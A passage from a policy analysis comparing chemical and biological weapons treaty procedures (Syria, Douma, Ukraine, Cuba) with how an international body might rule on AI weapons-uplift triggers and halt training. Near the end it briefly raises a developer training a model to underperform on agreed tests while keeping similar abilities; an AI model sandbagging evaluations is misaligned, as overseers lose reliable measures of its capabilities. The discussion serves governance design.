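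On 8 April 2020, three years after the attacks, the team concluded that there were "reasonable grounds to believe" that the Syrian air force had carried out all three. OPCW's *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021) repeats the team's findings on the aircraft type, airbase and approximate time of each attack, and on the minimum number of people affected. According to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020), the Technical Secretariat had never before formally accused a member state of using chemical weapons.

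The Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare where it had made and stored the weapons, declare any it still had, and resolve the gaps in its original declaration. OPCW's *Report of the Ninety-Fourth Session of the Executive Council* (2020) records the vote on 9 July 2020 as 29 to 3, with 9 abstentions. China, Iran and Russia voted no, and the decision passed with one more vote than it needed.

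Syria did none of the three things. On 21 April 2021 the Conference suspended Syria's right to vote, to stand for election to the Council, and to hold office in the OPCW's organs. The vote was 87 in favour and 15 against, with 34 abstentions, according to OPCW's *Report of the Twenty-Fifth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2021). Newsday describes the suspension as the first such sanction on a member state. If abstentions counted in the Conference as they do in the Council, 87 votes out of 136 would have fallen just short of two thirds.

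The states that lost these votes attacked the investigators' authority and motives at least as much as their evidence. In its *Explanation of Vote on the Draft Decision* (2020), China complained that some states had "forcibly pushed" the 2018 decision through by a vote. The Arms Control Association's *OPCW Presses Syria on Chemical Weapons* reports that a senior Chinese arms control official called the Council's decision "politically motivated" and the investigation "flawed". In 2021 Russia complained that the OPCW and its investigators had exceeded their mandate, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations*.

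These complaints persuaded few other governments. The Trench's *Remarks at the CWCC webinar on 'Reinforcing the Norm Against Chemical Weapons'* (2021) compares how states voted in 2018 and 2021. Eleven states moved from abstaining to yes and two from no to yes, while six moved from yes to abstaining. Support was weaker in November 2023, when the Conference called on members to prevent transfers of certain chemicals and equipment to Syria. That vote was 69 to 10, with 45 abstentions, according to The Independent's *Members of global chemical weapons watchdog vote*.

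Of the countries with leading AI developers, the United States, Britain and France voted yes in both 2020 and 2021, China voted no, and the United Arab Emirates abstained. A ruling against a Chinese model could easily divide them in the same way, but these votes are a poor guide to how they would vote on a ruling against an American one.

### How Syria got its vote back

Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and its successor cooperated with the OPCW. In October 2025 Fernando Arias, then the Director-General, told the Council that samples from one Syrian site contained indicators of nerve agents. OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) also records his conclusion that the old government had "continuously, but unsuccessfully" tried to mislead the Secretariat. On 15 June 2026 the new government added facilities, munitions and storage sites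 to the old government's declaration. The Secretariat had been right to doubt that declaration, but confirming this took a change of government.

Under the 2021 decision, Syria would regain its rights once the Director-General reported that it had completed all three measures. It never met that condition. Abdulghany, in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*, notes that 19 of the 26 issues with the declaration were still open on 29 June 2026. But the Conference had already allowed the Council to restore the rights "taking into account any progress made", in its decision of 28 November 2025, OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025). The decision added that this set no precedent. The Council restored the rights by consensus on 9 July 2026, just over five years after the suspension. DW reports that the OPCW cited a "significant change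 in circumstances". In November a Syrian delegation was still asking for a timetable to end the other exceptional measures on the country, according to Arab News.

The decision was sensible, because punishing the new government for what Assad had hidden would have helped nobody. It also shows that members will replace a technical condition with a political judgement when enough of them want to. Similarly, a halt agreement might allow training to resume only after a particular test, but its parties could later agree to a looser condition.

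### Douma

The attack on Douma, near Damascus, led to the most damaging dispute over the OPCW's own work. Witnesses said a gas attack killed 43 people in the rebel-held town on 7 April 2018. Diplomat Magazine's *OPCW Issues Fact-Finding Mission Report on Chemical Weapons Use Allegation in Douma* (2019) describes how the fact-finding mission combined samples, witness interviews, toxicology and ballistics. On 1 March 2019, nearly 11 months later, the mission reported reasonable grounds to conclude that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. Security Council Report's *Syria* (2019) notes that chlorine breaks down quickly in the environment, which made its use harder to establish than that of sarin.

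Syria rejected the report within a week, according to Shephard Media's *Syrian government rejects watchdog report on deadly chlorine attack* (2019). Syria and Russia then sent technical objections, and OPCW (2019) published written replies to both in May.

The more serious criticism came from inside the organisation. Ian Henderson, an OPCW engineer, had written an assessment that the two gas cylinders had more probably been placed by hand than dropped from the air. If he was right, the scene had been staged. His assessment leaked in May 2019. A second former inspector objected that the final report had left out doubts from an earlier draft, including doubts about whether the victims' symptoms matched chlorine poisoning.

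The OPCW held an inquiry into the leaks. In February 2020 it announced that both men had breached confidentiality and that neither had seen all the evidence, because much of the analysis took place after their involvement had ended. Arias stood by the report. The two men's incomplete view of the evidence was a fair reason to give their opinions less weight, but it did not answer their arguments. The Investigation and Identification Team gave a better answer in January 2023. It examined the claim that the attack had been staged, found nothing to support it, and concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders. Arias presented that finding to the Security Council, as UN News' *'Reasonable grounds' to believe Syrian Government was behind deadly chlorine gas attack* reports. By then nearly five years had passed since the attack,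 and Syria and Russia still rejected the conclusion.

A panel measuring uplift should expect similar disagreements among its own staff. For example, competent analysts could defend relying on either the Hong trial's main result or its pooled analysis. If the panel published only the majority's view and someone later leaked the dissenting views, the developer's government would have a strong excuse to ignore the ruling.

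### Ukraine

The chemical in the Ukrainian case is CS, a common tear gas. Police may use it, but the CWC forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare. Finding it on a battlefield therefore proves less than finding sarin would, because investigators also have to establish who released it and why.

In reports on three visits to Ukraine, OPCW teams confirmed the presence of CS. By October 2025 Ukraine had reported more than 10,000 breaches of the convention since the 2022 invasion, according to the UK government. The Secretariat cannot start an investigation on its own initiative, so its next steps depend on requests from member states. On 7 July 2025 Ukraine asked for further support with its own investigations, and Russia asked for help with allegations against Ukraine. The Secretariat sent Russia a list of questions two weeks later, and Russia took until 17 September to answer.

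In November 2026 Ukraine published a national report accusing Russian forces of using riot control agents. Britain then told the Conference that the OPCW Secretariat had confirmed the report's methodology met the Secretariat's high standards. The Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* calls for the OPCW to identify those responsible. The OPCW has not done so, more than four years after the full-scale invasion began, and Russia denies the accusations.

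Halt parties could copy this division of work, with a national body investigating and an international one checking the method. Britain's AISI, for instance, could run an uplift trial and an international panel could review it. But Ukraine could collect evidence on its own territory, whereas a government worried about an American model would need American cooperation to test it properly.

### Two complaints about biological weapons

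On 21 October 1996 a US government crop-dusting plane flew over the Cuban province of Matanzas on an authorised route. A Cuban airline crew saw it release some kind of mist. Two months later Cuba found an outbreak of *Thrips palmi*, an insect that destroys crops, and accused the United States of spreading it. The American government replied that the pilot had released smoke to make his plane visible to the airliner.

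On 30 June 1997, Cuba asked for a formal meeting under Article V of the BWC. Members met in Geneva from 25 to 27 August, heard both sides and invited written comments, which about a dozen governments sent. In December the British chairman, Ian Soutar, reported that it had not been possible to reach a definitive conclusion, citing the technical complexity of the subject and the passage of time. There was no vote, and neither government changed its position.

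The parties agreed that the insects were in Cuba but disputed whether they would have arrived without the plane, since the species had already been spreading through the Caribbean. Uplift raises the same kind of question. Cuba had no way to observe what would have happened in 1996 without the flight, but uplift testers can recruit a comparison group.

Russia made the other complaint in June 2022, accusing the United States and Ukraine of running a military biological programme in Ukrainian laboratories that had received American support. Both governments said the laboratories worked on public health and disease surveillance. Members of the BWC met from 5 to 9 September and could not agree on whether the answers had resolved Russia's questions.

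Russia then complained to the Security Council under Article VI, which no state had done before. It proposed that a commission of all 15 Council members investigate. On 2 November 2022 Russia and China voted for the proposal, the United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained. The proposal needed nine votes, so it would have failed even if no permanent member had opposed it. Russia did not accept the outcome and raised its allegations again at the BWC review conference later that month.

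Both biological cases ended much sooner than the Syrian ones, mainly because nobody gathered new evidence. Cuba's case ended less than six months after its request, and Russia's after about four.

### Where an uplift finding would fall

| Case | Question | Who found the facts | Time taken | Decision (for, against, abstaining) | Did the losing side accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novichoks | Should the treaty list these chemicals? | Proposing states and the Secretariat | 13 months from the proposal | Consensus | Yes |
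| Sedative aerosols | May police use them? | The SAB, on the science | About seven years | 85, 10, 33 | No; Russia disputes its legal force |
| Ltamenah | Who carried out the attacks? | OPCW investigators | Three years to a finding, four to the suspension | Council 29, 3, 9; Conference 87, 15, 34 | Not Assad's government; the next one cooperated |
| Douma | Was chlorine used, and by whom? | OPCW investigators | 11 months on use, nearly five years on the culprit | No separate vote | No |
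| Ukraine | Who used tear gas in combat? | OPCW experts on the substance; Ukraine on responsibility | Unfinished after more than four years | None yet | Russia denies the accusations |
| Cuba's complaint | Did an American plane spread the insects? | Nobody independent | Under six months | No conclusion | Neither side changed its position |
| Russia's complaint | Were Ukrainian laboratories part of a weapons programme? | Nobody independent | About four months | Security Council 2, 3, 10 | No |

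An uplift test most resembles the laboratory work in these cases, because trained people follow a set method and report a result. But governments may accept that result less readily than they accept the identity of a nerve agent. Two uplift trials can produce different results even when both are run competently and honestly, which should not happen with two analyses of the same nerve agent.

The consequences of a ruling on an AI trigger would be closer to those in the Syrian case, and they probably matter more than the form of the question. A ruling would name a company and order it to stop a very valuable activity. The company's government would have strong reasons to challenge the method, the panel's motives and rival states' votes, much as Russia and China did over Syria. It might still accept a ruling more easily than an attribution of a chemical attack, since meeting a trigger breaks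 no treaty.

The Novichok case supports writing the trigger by consensus, and the Syrian votes support deciding by majority whether particular models meet it. The Syrian votes also suggest that the outvoted states would resent such rulings.

The OPCW's investigators have also never named a major power. They have attributed attacks to Syrian government forces and to the Islamic State group, neither of which had much power to retaliate against the organisation. In the Salisbury case and, so far, in Ukraine, the OPCW identified a chemical without naming who used it. Both BWC complaints accused the United States, and neither led to a finding against it. A ruling on a leading AI model would almost certainly concern an American or Chinese company, so it would be a much harder test than any the OPCW has faced in Syria.

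Halt parties should be careful about borrowing the OPCW's standard of proof, "reasonable grounds to believe", which nobody has defined as a percentage. The standard works fairly well when the evidence includes bomb fragments and flight records. It would be harder to apply to the Hong trial, whose pooled estimate put the chance that uplift was at least 2 at roughly 13%. A rival could argue that this gives reasonable grounds for a halt, and the developer's government could argue that it clearly does not.

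All seven cases concern weapons, chemicals, insects or laboratories, and none concerns a forecast of what a tool will let people do. The case on sedatives comes closest, because the SAB had to predict what an aerosol would do to a crowd. But doctors have measured the effects of drugs on the human body for decades, and the SAB had the deaths in Moscow as evidence. It is far harder to predict how much a new model will help people who have never used it.

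Checking afterwards whether a ruling on an AI trigger had been right would also be harder. In Syria, a new government opened sites and documents that confirmed the Secretariat's suspicions about the old declaration. A developer's files might one day show that it had hidden a test result, but not what a would-be attacker would have managed without the model.

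## What could follow from a ruling

Both weapons conventions offer ways to put pressure on a government that may have broken the treaty, but neither lets anyone stop a company's training run. That would require an order under national law.

### Pressure on governments

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Executive Council consults a state whose compliance is in doubt and can ask it to fix the problem by a deadline. If the state misses the deadline, Article XII allows the Conference, on the Council's recommendation, to restrict or suspend the state's rights until it acts. The Conference suspended Syria's vote in this way. It cannot expel a member, because Article VIII protects every party's membership.

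If banned activities could seriously damage the convention, the Conference may also recommend "collective measures", such as trade restrictions. Each member would decide for itself whether to adopt them. The Conference must bring cases "of particular gravity" to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council, but its members judge which cases are that grave.

The OPCW has also handled breaches more gently. When states, including the United States and Russia, missed the treaty's deadlines for destroying their stockpiles, the OPCW used what *The OPCW's Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2017) calls an "informal noncompliance procedure".

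Article XII of the CWC would not apply to a government that merely ignored an uplift ruling, because the article enforces obligations under the CWC and the duty to halt would be in another agreement. The parties to that agreement could add similar penalties to it, but they might struggle to find one that worked. Al-Bab's *Syria's non-compliance over chemical weapons causes dilemma* (2020) predicted that Assad's government would probably not comply if it lost its vote at the OPCW, and that it might retaliate by obstructing investigations. The United States could retaliate more effectively by withholding its contribution, which is supposed to cover about a fifth of the OPCW's budget.

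Restricting chip sales would put little pressure on China, because Washington already restricts them. It tightened those restrictions days before the two countries' leaders met in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Closing markets to the developer might work better, since the penalty would fall on the company. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports that French President Emmanuel Macron wants market access to depend on accepting the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security, which 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders have signed. Halt parties could likewise exclude a developer that kept training after a ruling, although its government might retaliate with tariffs.

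For biological weapons, the only formal route is the Security Council. The convention's members promise to cooperate with any investigation the Council opens, according to the summary of Article VI in UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*. The Council can also impose sanctions that bind every UN member, including states outside a halt agreement. But the United States, China, Britain and France could each veto measures against their own companies.

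### From a ruling to an order

Governments carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention through their own laws. VERTIC's *National Implementation Measures* recommends licensing for work with listed chemicals, monitoring of industry and powers to prosecute offenders. India's implementing bill, which the legal website Indian Kanoon reproduces in part, proposed requiring people in relevant work to register and penalizing those who broke the rules.

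A halt law would need similar parts, including a register of large training runs and an official who could order one to stop within days. It would have to cover runs that a company moves to a data centre abroad. It would also have to settle what happens to the model that met the trigger, because stopping training would leave it on the developer's servers and possibly in public use.

In the United States, signing an agreement would not make an uplift ruling binding on the courts unless Congress had already made such rulings enforceable. In 2004 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) ruled that American courts had to review the cases of Mexican prisoners whom officials had not told of their right to consular help. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court accepted that the United States had an international duty to comply, but held that the judgment did not bind Texas courts without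 an act of Congress, and Texas executed José Medellín that August.

### Automatic effect or a second decision

A halt agreement could require training to stop as soon as the body finds that a model has met the trigger. Or it could have the body send its finding to governments, which would then decide whether to order a halt.

The CWC already has one automatic penalty. A member that owes two years of contributions loses its vote, though the Conference can restore it if the member could not help falling behind. This works because a debt is easy to calculate. An uplift finding involves far more judgement, so an automatic halt would give great power to whoever made the finding.

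Speed is the main argument for having a ruling take effect automatically. More than nine months passed between the Council's request to Syria and the suspension of Syria's vote, and a developer could finish a training run in that time. Requiring a second decision would also reopen the bargaining once governments know whose company has met the trigger. That company could lobby its own government for an exemption, and the government could offer other states favours for their votes.

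On the other hand, experts who know that their answer will stop a very expensive project may demand more evidence than the agreement requires. Governments can also consider matters outside a panel's expertise, such as whether a developer in a country outside the agreement is about to train a similar model, in which case a halt might add little safety. A government that has just voted for a halt is also more likely to enforce it.

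A short automatic halt would keep much of the benefit of both. Training could stop for 90 days, and the halt would then continue unless two thirds of the governments rejected the finding. That would be enough time to repeat the automated tests and check the analysis, but hardly enough to recruit volunteers and run another eight-week trial. Developers save copies of a model during training and can resume from them, so the main harm from a mistaken halt of this length would be lost time and idle computers.

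### Challenging a ruling

Article XIV of the Chemical Weapons Convention covers disputes over what the treaty means or how it applies. The states involved, or a state and the OPCW, must first try to settle the dispute by negotiation or another peaceful method they choose. They can take it to the ICJ only if both sides agree. The Executive Council may offer to mediate, and the Conference can set up a body to help.

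This procedure would suit a complaint that the OPCW had no power to rule on AI, but not a developer's complaint that a panel had wrongly counted two participants as novices. Companies cannot use the procedure, the developer's complaint would not concern the meaning of the CWC, and a government that liked the ruling could refuse to go to court.

The Conference and the Council can each ask the International Court of Justice (ICJ) for an advisory opinion on a legal question within the scope of the OPCW's activities, if the UN General Assembly authorises the request. The ICJ's *Handbook* (2019) explains that this route is open to certain international organs and agencies. A single government cannot use it. An outvoted government would therefore need support from states that had just voted against it. In the Council, the request would probably need 28 votes.

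An advisory opinion is also slow and does not bind anyone. The Court took about 19 months to deliver its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. Asking for an opinion would make much more sense before the first case, to settle whether the OPCW may do this work.

At least one proposal for an AI treaty borrows these clauses. *Article XI*, the disputes article of a draft published by If Anyone Builds It, follows the CWC's Article XIV on mediation and Article XII on remedies. Its commentary credits the Executive Council with the power to recommend remedies for serious damage, but the CWC gives that power to the Conference. Drafters who copy the clause should decide which body they want to hold the power, because the two count abstentions differently.

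Article XIV of the CWC leaves penalties in force while a dispute continues. A halt agreement should probably do the same, since every developer would appeal if an appeal let training resume. In return, the developer should get a quick hearing before experts who had no part in the first finding.

### Lifting a halt

The developer would usually be the first to want a halt lifted, and could ask through its government. Other halt parties should be able to ask too, and the panel should have to look again when its finding expires.

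The evidence needed depends on what the developer claims. If it claims that the first trial was wrong, a larger trial could show this. If it claims to have removed the dangerous knowledge from the model, testers could check with the safeguards off. Better filters would make no difference under a trigger that ignores safeguards. The danger could also fall because of changes outside the model, for instance if every DNA supplier began to screen its orders. Measured uplift on laboratory tasks could then stay the same, and governments would have to decide whether to change the trigger.

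Removing dangerous knowledge from a model often requires more training, which a complete halt would forbid. The agreement would need to exempt this work, limit the computation it could use, and provide supervisors who could check that the developer was not improving the model in other ways.

It would also need a rule on repeated tests. Suppose a model is above the trigger, but each new trial has a 15% chance of wrongly placing it below. A developer that could resume training after any one favourable result would have about a 48% chance of getting at least one within four trials. The panel should therefore combine all valid trials of the same version rather than rely on the latest.

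Governments may fail to agree on whether to lift the halt. In the earlier example of twelve halt parties, two stand aside and a decision needs seven of the remaining ten votes, so any four voting governments can block it. Four of the developer's rivals can therefore keep the halt in place for years if it lasts until governments vote to lift it, and four of the developer's friends can end it if it lapses without a vote to renew it.

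A better rule would let the halt lapse after a year unless the panel finds, based on new tests, that the model still meets the trigger. If the panel could not agree either, the outcome would depend on who had the burden of proof. A developer that had to prove its model was below the trigger could then be halted indefinitely because the evidence was weak, so the parties might let it resume under close supervision after a second inconclusive trial.

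### How much to explain

A ruling that gives its full reasoning could help attackers. To justify a finding of high uplift, the panel has to explain where novices failed without the model, how the model helped them, and why success at a harmless task implies success with a weapon. An attacker could learn from that explanation which model to use and which step to ask about. But if the panel explains nothing, the developer's government can easily dismiss the ruling as political. Russia and China made that complaint about the OPCW's findings on Syria even though the investigators had published their reasoning.

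Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires the OPCW to protect confidential information and lets the Council inform members about compliance concerns, but neither that article nor Article XII requires anyone to publish reasons. A referral to the UN must include "relevant information and conclusions", so it could spread dangerous details to many more governments.

Graded publication would give different readers different amounts of detail:

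| Reader | What they would receive |
|---|---|
| The public | The result, the model version, the method, the numbers in each group, the range of uncertainty and the number of experts who disagreed |
| Governments in the halt agreement | The harmless tasks in detail and the results for each |
| Vetted experts from each party, reading in a secure room | The model's answers and the reasoning that connects the tasks to a weapon |

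Much of what people would dispute is safe to publish. In the hypothetical trial, anyone could examine the argument over the eleven, the six and the two people with laboratory experience without learning anything about weapons. Anthropic already publishes its models' scores on virology tests. Only the last step of the reasoning, from the harmless task to the weapon, would have to stay secret.

The panel could publish a cryptographic hash of the secret part on the day of the ruling. Anyone who later read that part could check that nobody had changed it, though this would not show that the reasoning was sound.

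A Chinese expert who read an American model's answers in a secure reading room might still learn something about weapons and about the model. The United States could have a right to reject individual readers, but not to bar China from sending any readers at all, because China would then have to take the most important part of the ruling on trust. The public part of the ruling also carries a risk, because it would identify a model that helps people make weapons. The developer should therefore have to restrict access to that model before the panel announces its finding.

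### What governments say about binding limits

President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders on 19 November 2026 that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. He added that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management. The article also quotes Chinese President Xi Jinping as wanting AI "always under human control" and reports that he called for more laws and monitoring. Xi sounds more open to regulation, but his remarks do not commit China to letting an international body stop a Chinese company's work.

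The US and Chinese governments have agreed to talk. Before the leaders met, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also said they had agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that after the meeting he said both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decisions AI makes. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reported a broader agreement without giving its terms, but The Straits Times found no major breakthrough. Shared testing methods could help with an uplift trigger, but neither government has promised to stop training because of a test result.

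China and the United States have both refused much weaker commitments. In February 2026 they declined to sign a non-binding pledge on military AI, though 35 of the 85 countries present did, including Britain and France, according to Asia Financial's *China, US Opt Out of Global Pledge on AI Use*.

Several other governments want international controls. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) reports that Norway's prime minister and Finland's president have suggested a global supervisory regime, and that Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney has proposed a "technology stability" body. NDTV's *Canada PM Says Lack Of Global Governance On AI An "Enormous Risk"* quotes Carney naming biohazards among the dangers, but he asked "at a minimum" only for monitoring methods and shared lessons from incidents.

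On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham told Parliament he would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Charter" on keeping AI under human control. Al Bayan's *العالم أمام نقطة تحول.. بريطانيا تسعى لكبح تطور الذكاء الاصطناعي* describes plans for independent experts to evaluate models and for developers to report risks. Those evaluations and reports would give a ruling body some of the evidence it needs. The charter is still a proposal, and the plan does not aim to stop AI development.

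Negotiations on autonomous weapons show how hard it would be to go further. Nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules quickly, but the United States, Israel and Russia objected, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). The talks required every member's agreement and ended on 21 November with a decision to continue discussions for two more years. Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador who also chairs the BWC Working Group, said "Diplomats are very slow," according to Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

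These statements are better evidence of who would join a halt agreement than of who would obey a ruling after joining. An American government that had signed such an agreement and persuaded Congress to pass the necessary law would already have changed its position. Under its present policy, the United States would almost certainly reject a ruling against an American company. It might comply if it already wanted a halt and the agreement gave it good reason to believe that Chinese developers would stop too.

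## One uplift claim taken through both institutions

In a real dispute, the filing, testing, advice, vote and order would have to happen in sequence, so their delays would add up. The invented case below illustrates by how much.

On Monday 3 April 2028, a developer reports results for a new model. It tested the model with trained non-specialists, people who are familiar with laboratory work but have never worked in the field concerned. One group of 120 people tried a harmless stand-in for a step towards a chemical weapon, and another 120 did the same for a biological weapon. In each group, half had the model and the internet, and half had only the internet.

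| Task | Finished with the model | Finished without it | Ratio | 95% interval | Chance that the true ratio is at least 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 24 of 60 | 11 of 60 | 2.2 | 1.2 to 4.0 | About 61% |
| Biological | 21 of 60 | 10 of 60 | 2.1 | 1.1 to 4.1 | About 56% |

Twelve states, including the developer's government (the host), have signed a halt agreement with a trigger of "at least 2 times" uplift on either task. The host disputes the result because the lower ends of both intervals are close to no uplift. On the same day, a rival government that is also a party calls for a halt.

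Neither institution could accept this case today. So suppose that the OPCW's Conference has agreed to rule on chemical triggers for the halt parties, and that the 2027 review conference has created the science mechanism roughly as drafted in October 2025. Both institutions would otherwise keep their present rules and practices.

### The chemical half in The Hague

The rival files a request for clarification with the Executive Council, and nobody screens it first. Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires the Council to inform all the other members, so 193 governments soon know about the claim. The host replies within the ten days allowed, sending the developer's public report and a note about the width of the interval.

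The rival calls this inadequate and asks for a group of experts. The Council may set up such a group but does not have to, so members now argue for the first time about whether the case is admissible. The host's allies say that the case involves no chemicals and no suspected breach. The rival replies that Article IX also covers ambiguous situations and that the Conference has accepted the work. If the Council agrees, the Director-General has few staff who can test a frontier model and must recruit outsiders.

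These experts can test the model only if the host and the developer let them. They write a factual report, and the Director-General asks the SAB whether the stand-in task is close enough to the real step. The rival can then request a special session of the Council, and the host would be entitled to join even without a seat. A ruling needs 28 votes. If the vote narrowly fails, the rival can seek a special session of the Conference, without the usual 60-day wait if it believes its doubts "warrant urgent consideration". After a ruling, the host still has to order the developer to stop.

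| Step | Fast (weeks) | Slow (weeks) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request and reply | 2 | 4 | The convention's deadlines; the slow case has a second round |
| Council asks for experts | 1 | 4 | 72 hours' notice of a meeting; abstentions can delay the decision until a later one |
| Recruiting experts and agreeing on access | 6 | 26 | The AI working group started about six months after the Director-General announced it |
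| Testing | 8 | 52 | Rechecking the data and repeating computer-based tests, or running a new trial, which took the Hong team more than a year |
| Advice from the SAB | 4 | 12 | An exchange of letters, or a specially arranged meeting |
| Ruling | 1 | 5 | A Council vote, or a defeat there followed by a special session of the Conference |
| Order to the developer | 1 | 4 | The host's own law |
| **Total** | **23** | **107** | |

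These figures are estimates, except for the treaty deadlines and notice periods. On these estimates, a ruling and an order would come between five months and two years after the request. Two years does not seem too pessimistic, given that the OPCW's finding on Ltamenah came three years after the attacks.

### The biological half in Geneva

In Geneva the rival has two routes and can use both at once. One is to request a formal meeting of all the parties under Article V of the BWC. The meeting Cuba requested in 1997 began eight weeks after the request, so this one might begin at the end of May 2028. If it went like the two earlier meetings, it would end by the autumn without reaching a conclusion.

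The rival can also ask the chair of the science mechanism, if it has one, to propose a temporary working group. According to CBW Events, in August 2026 the draft text on appointing the mechanism's officers still contained disputed wording about consensus. If the final text requires consensus, one government could block the appointment of a chair.

If a chair is in place and the host does not object, a working group could report in December 2028, eight months after the request. If the host objects, the topic has to go through the annual meeting, and governments would receive a report in December 2029, 20 months after the request.

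Even these dates assume that the annual meetings continue. The decision quoted in the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) provides for them only from 2023 to 2026, so the 2027 review conference would have to renew them. The host could also refuse to let the annual meeting assign the topic, and then there might be no report.

Nobody in Geneva would test the model. The working group could comment on the developer's figures, or on a trial by a national institute such as Britain's AISI if the developer gave that institute access. It might give good advice, for instance that 60 people in each group are too few to distinguish a ratio of 1.5 from one of 2.5.

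It is also unclear who would decide. The host could withhold its consent at the annual meeting, and again at the review conference due in about 2032. The rival might complain to the Security Council, but it would have to allege a breach of the treaty. The host might also have a veto there. The most likely result in Geneva is therefore a report after 8 to 20 months and no ruling.

### A toxin that both could claim

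Suppose the developer had also tested a two-stage task involving a toxin, which both conventions cover. The first stage is closer to biology and the second to chemistry. The rival files in both Geneva and The Hague. Geneva's experts examine the results of the first stage, and The Hague's experts examine those of the second. The organisers gave participants in the second stage everything they needed to begin it.

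| Stage | Finished with the model | Finished without it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (Geneva) | 46 of 60 | 40 of 60 | 1.15 |
| Second (The Hague) | 33 of 60 | 15 of 60 | 2.2 |
| Both stages in a row | About 42% | About 17% | 2.5 |

Geneva's experts report that the model is below the trigger, and the OPCW rules that it is above. Both are right about the stage they examined. The bottom row is based on the assumption that success at one stage does not change a person's chances at the other. The two ratios then multiply, so the uplift on the whole task is larger than either institution found.

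The outcome would be worse if each stage had a ratio of 1.5, because both institutions would then clear a model that makes success at the whole task 2.25 times as likely.

The two institutions could also reach different results from the same data. The Council might vote that the model had reached the trigger, while the working group in Geneva, which needs consensus, could only record that its members disagreed. The developer would then say that international experts had failed to find high uplift, and the rival would say that the OPCW had found it. To avoid this, the halt agreement would have to require a trial of the whole task and state in advance whether a finding by one institution is enough to stop training.

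### How far AI would move in the meantime

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 benchmarks into an index of general ability. Seventeen models led the index between February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and June 2026. The median model led for about seven weeks, and none led for 100 days.

At that pace, the lead would change about three times during the fast case in The Hague and about 15 times during the slow one. It would change about 12 times in the roughly 20 months that the OPCW's AI working group took from announcement to report, and a report in Geneva could take as long. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the problem, because Epoch AI counts any rise in the estimated score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error. A model can also take the lead without giving anyone more help with weapons.

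A two-year delay affects the two possible rulings differently. If the OPCW finds that the 2028 model reached the trigger, the finding probably applies to the developer's later models too, since they are likely to be at least as capable, but the developer will already have trained them. A finding that the 2028 model fell short provides very little evidence about its successors, and few people will still be using that model by then.

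Other developers would also catch up. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Even the fast case in The Hague takes longer than that. By the time the host's order took effect, people might be able to download a model of similar general ability, and stopping one developer's training would not take it away from them. Epoch's index does not measure weapons uplift, so an open model could match the disputed one overall and still be worse at the two tasks.

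### Standing panels and tests agreed in advance

If Anyone Builds It's *Article XI Dispute Resolution*, part of a draft AI treaty, tries to speed up the chemical convention's procedure. It cuts the time for answering a request from ten days to five and suggests that even five may be too long. In the invented case, this would save only five of the 161 days, because nearly all the delay comes from finding experts, testing the model and getting advice.

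A standing panel would remove much of it. Its members would have signed contracts and secrecy agreements before any case began, and the halt parties would already have settled how the panel gets access to a model. The OPCW's AI working group came close to recommending something like this. It concluded that "no single, time-limited assessment can remain sufficient", and suggested periodic assessments by staff, meetings of experts or focus groups of the SAB. The group wanted these to follow developments in AI and did not propose that they judge models, but turning a focus group that already met regularly into a panel would be easier than creating a new body.

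The parties could also agree on the tests in advance. The SAB would advise on the stand-in tasks and the method of analysis before anyone knew which model would come first, so a case would no longer include the four to 12 weeks the SAB needs. With a panel and agreed tests, the fast case in The Hague might take eight weeks: one for the host's reply, one to assemble the panel, four for testing, one for the ruling and one for the order. That is only slightly longer than the median leader on Epoch AI's index keeps its lead.

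Four weeks is enough only for computer-based tests. A laboratory trial as long as the Hong trial would bring the total to 12 weeks, even if volunteers were ready to start. A developer could also train its model to do badly on the agreed tests while leaving similar abilities untouched, so the panel would need a reserve of unpublished tasks and would have to replace them as they leaked.

The biological weapons convention's institutions in Geneva would gain much less. Their experts could answer sooner, but governments would still meet for three days in December, and the host could still object.

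### A halt while the case is heard

The rival will probably ask for training to stop at once. A provisional halt would come before any ruling and would be based on evidence that nobody outside the developer had checked.

The US government did something similar to two released models in June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, and on 12 June the government barred all foreign nationals from using them, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not check users' nationalities quickly enough, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the order on 30 June. The order concerned cyberattacks and access to finished models, so it is only a partial guide to a halt in training over weapons uplift.

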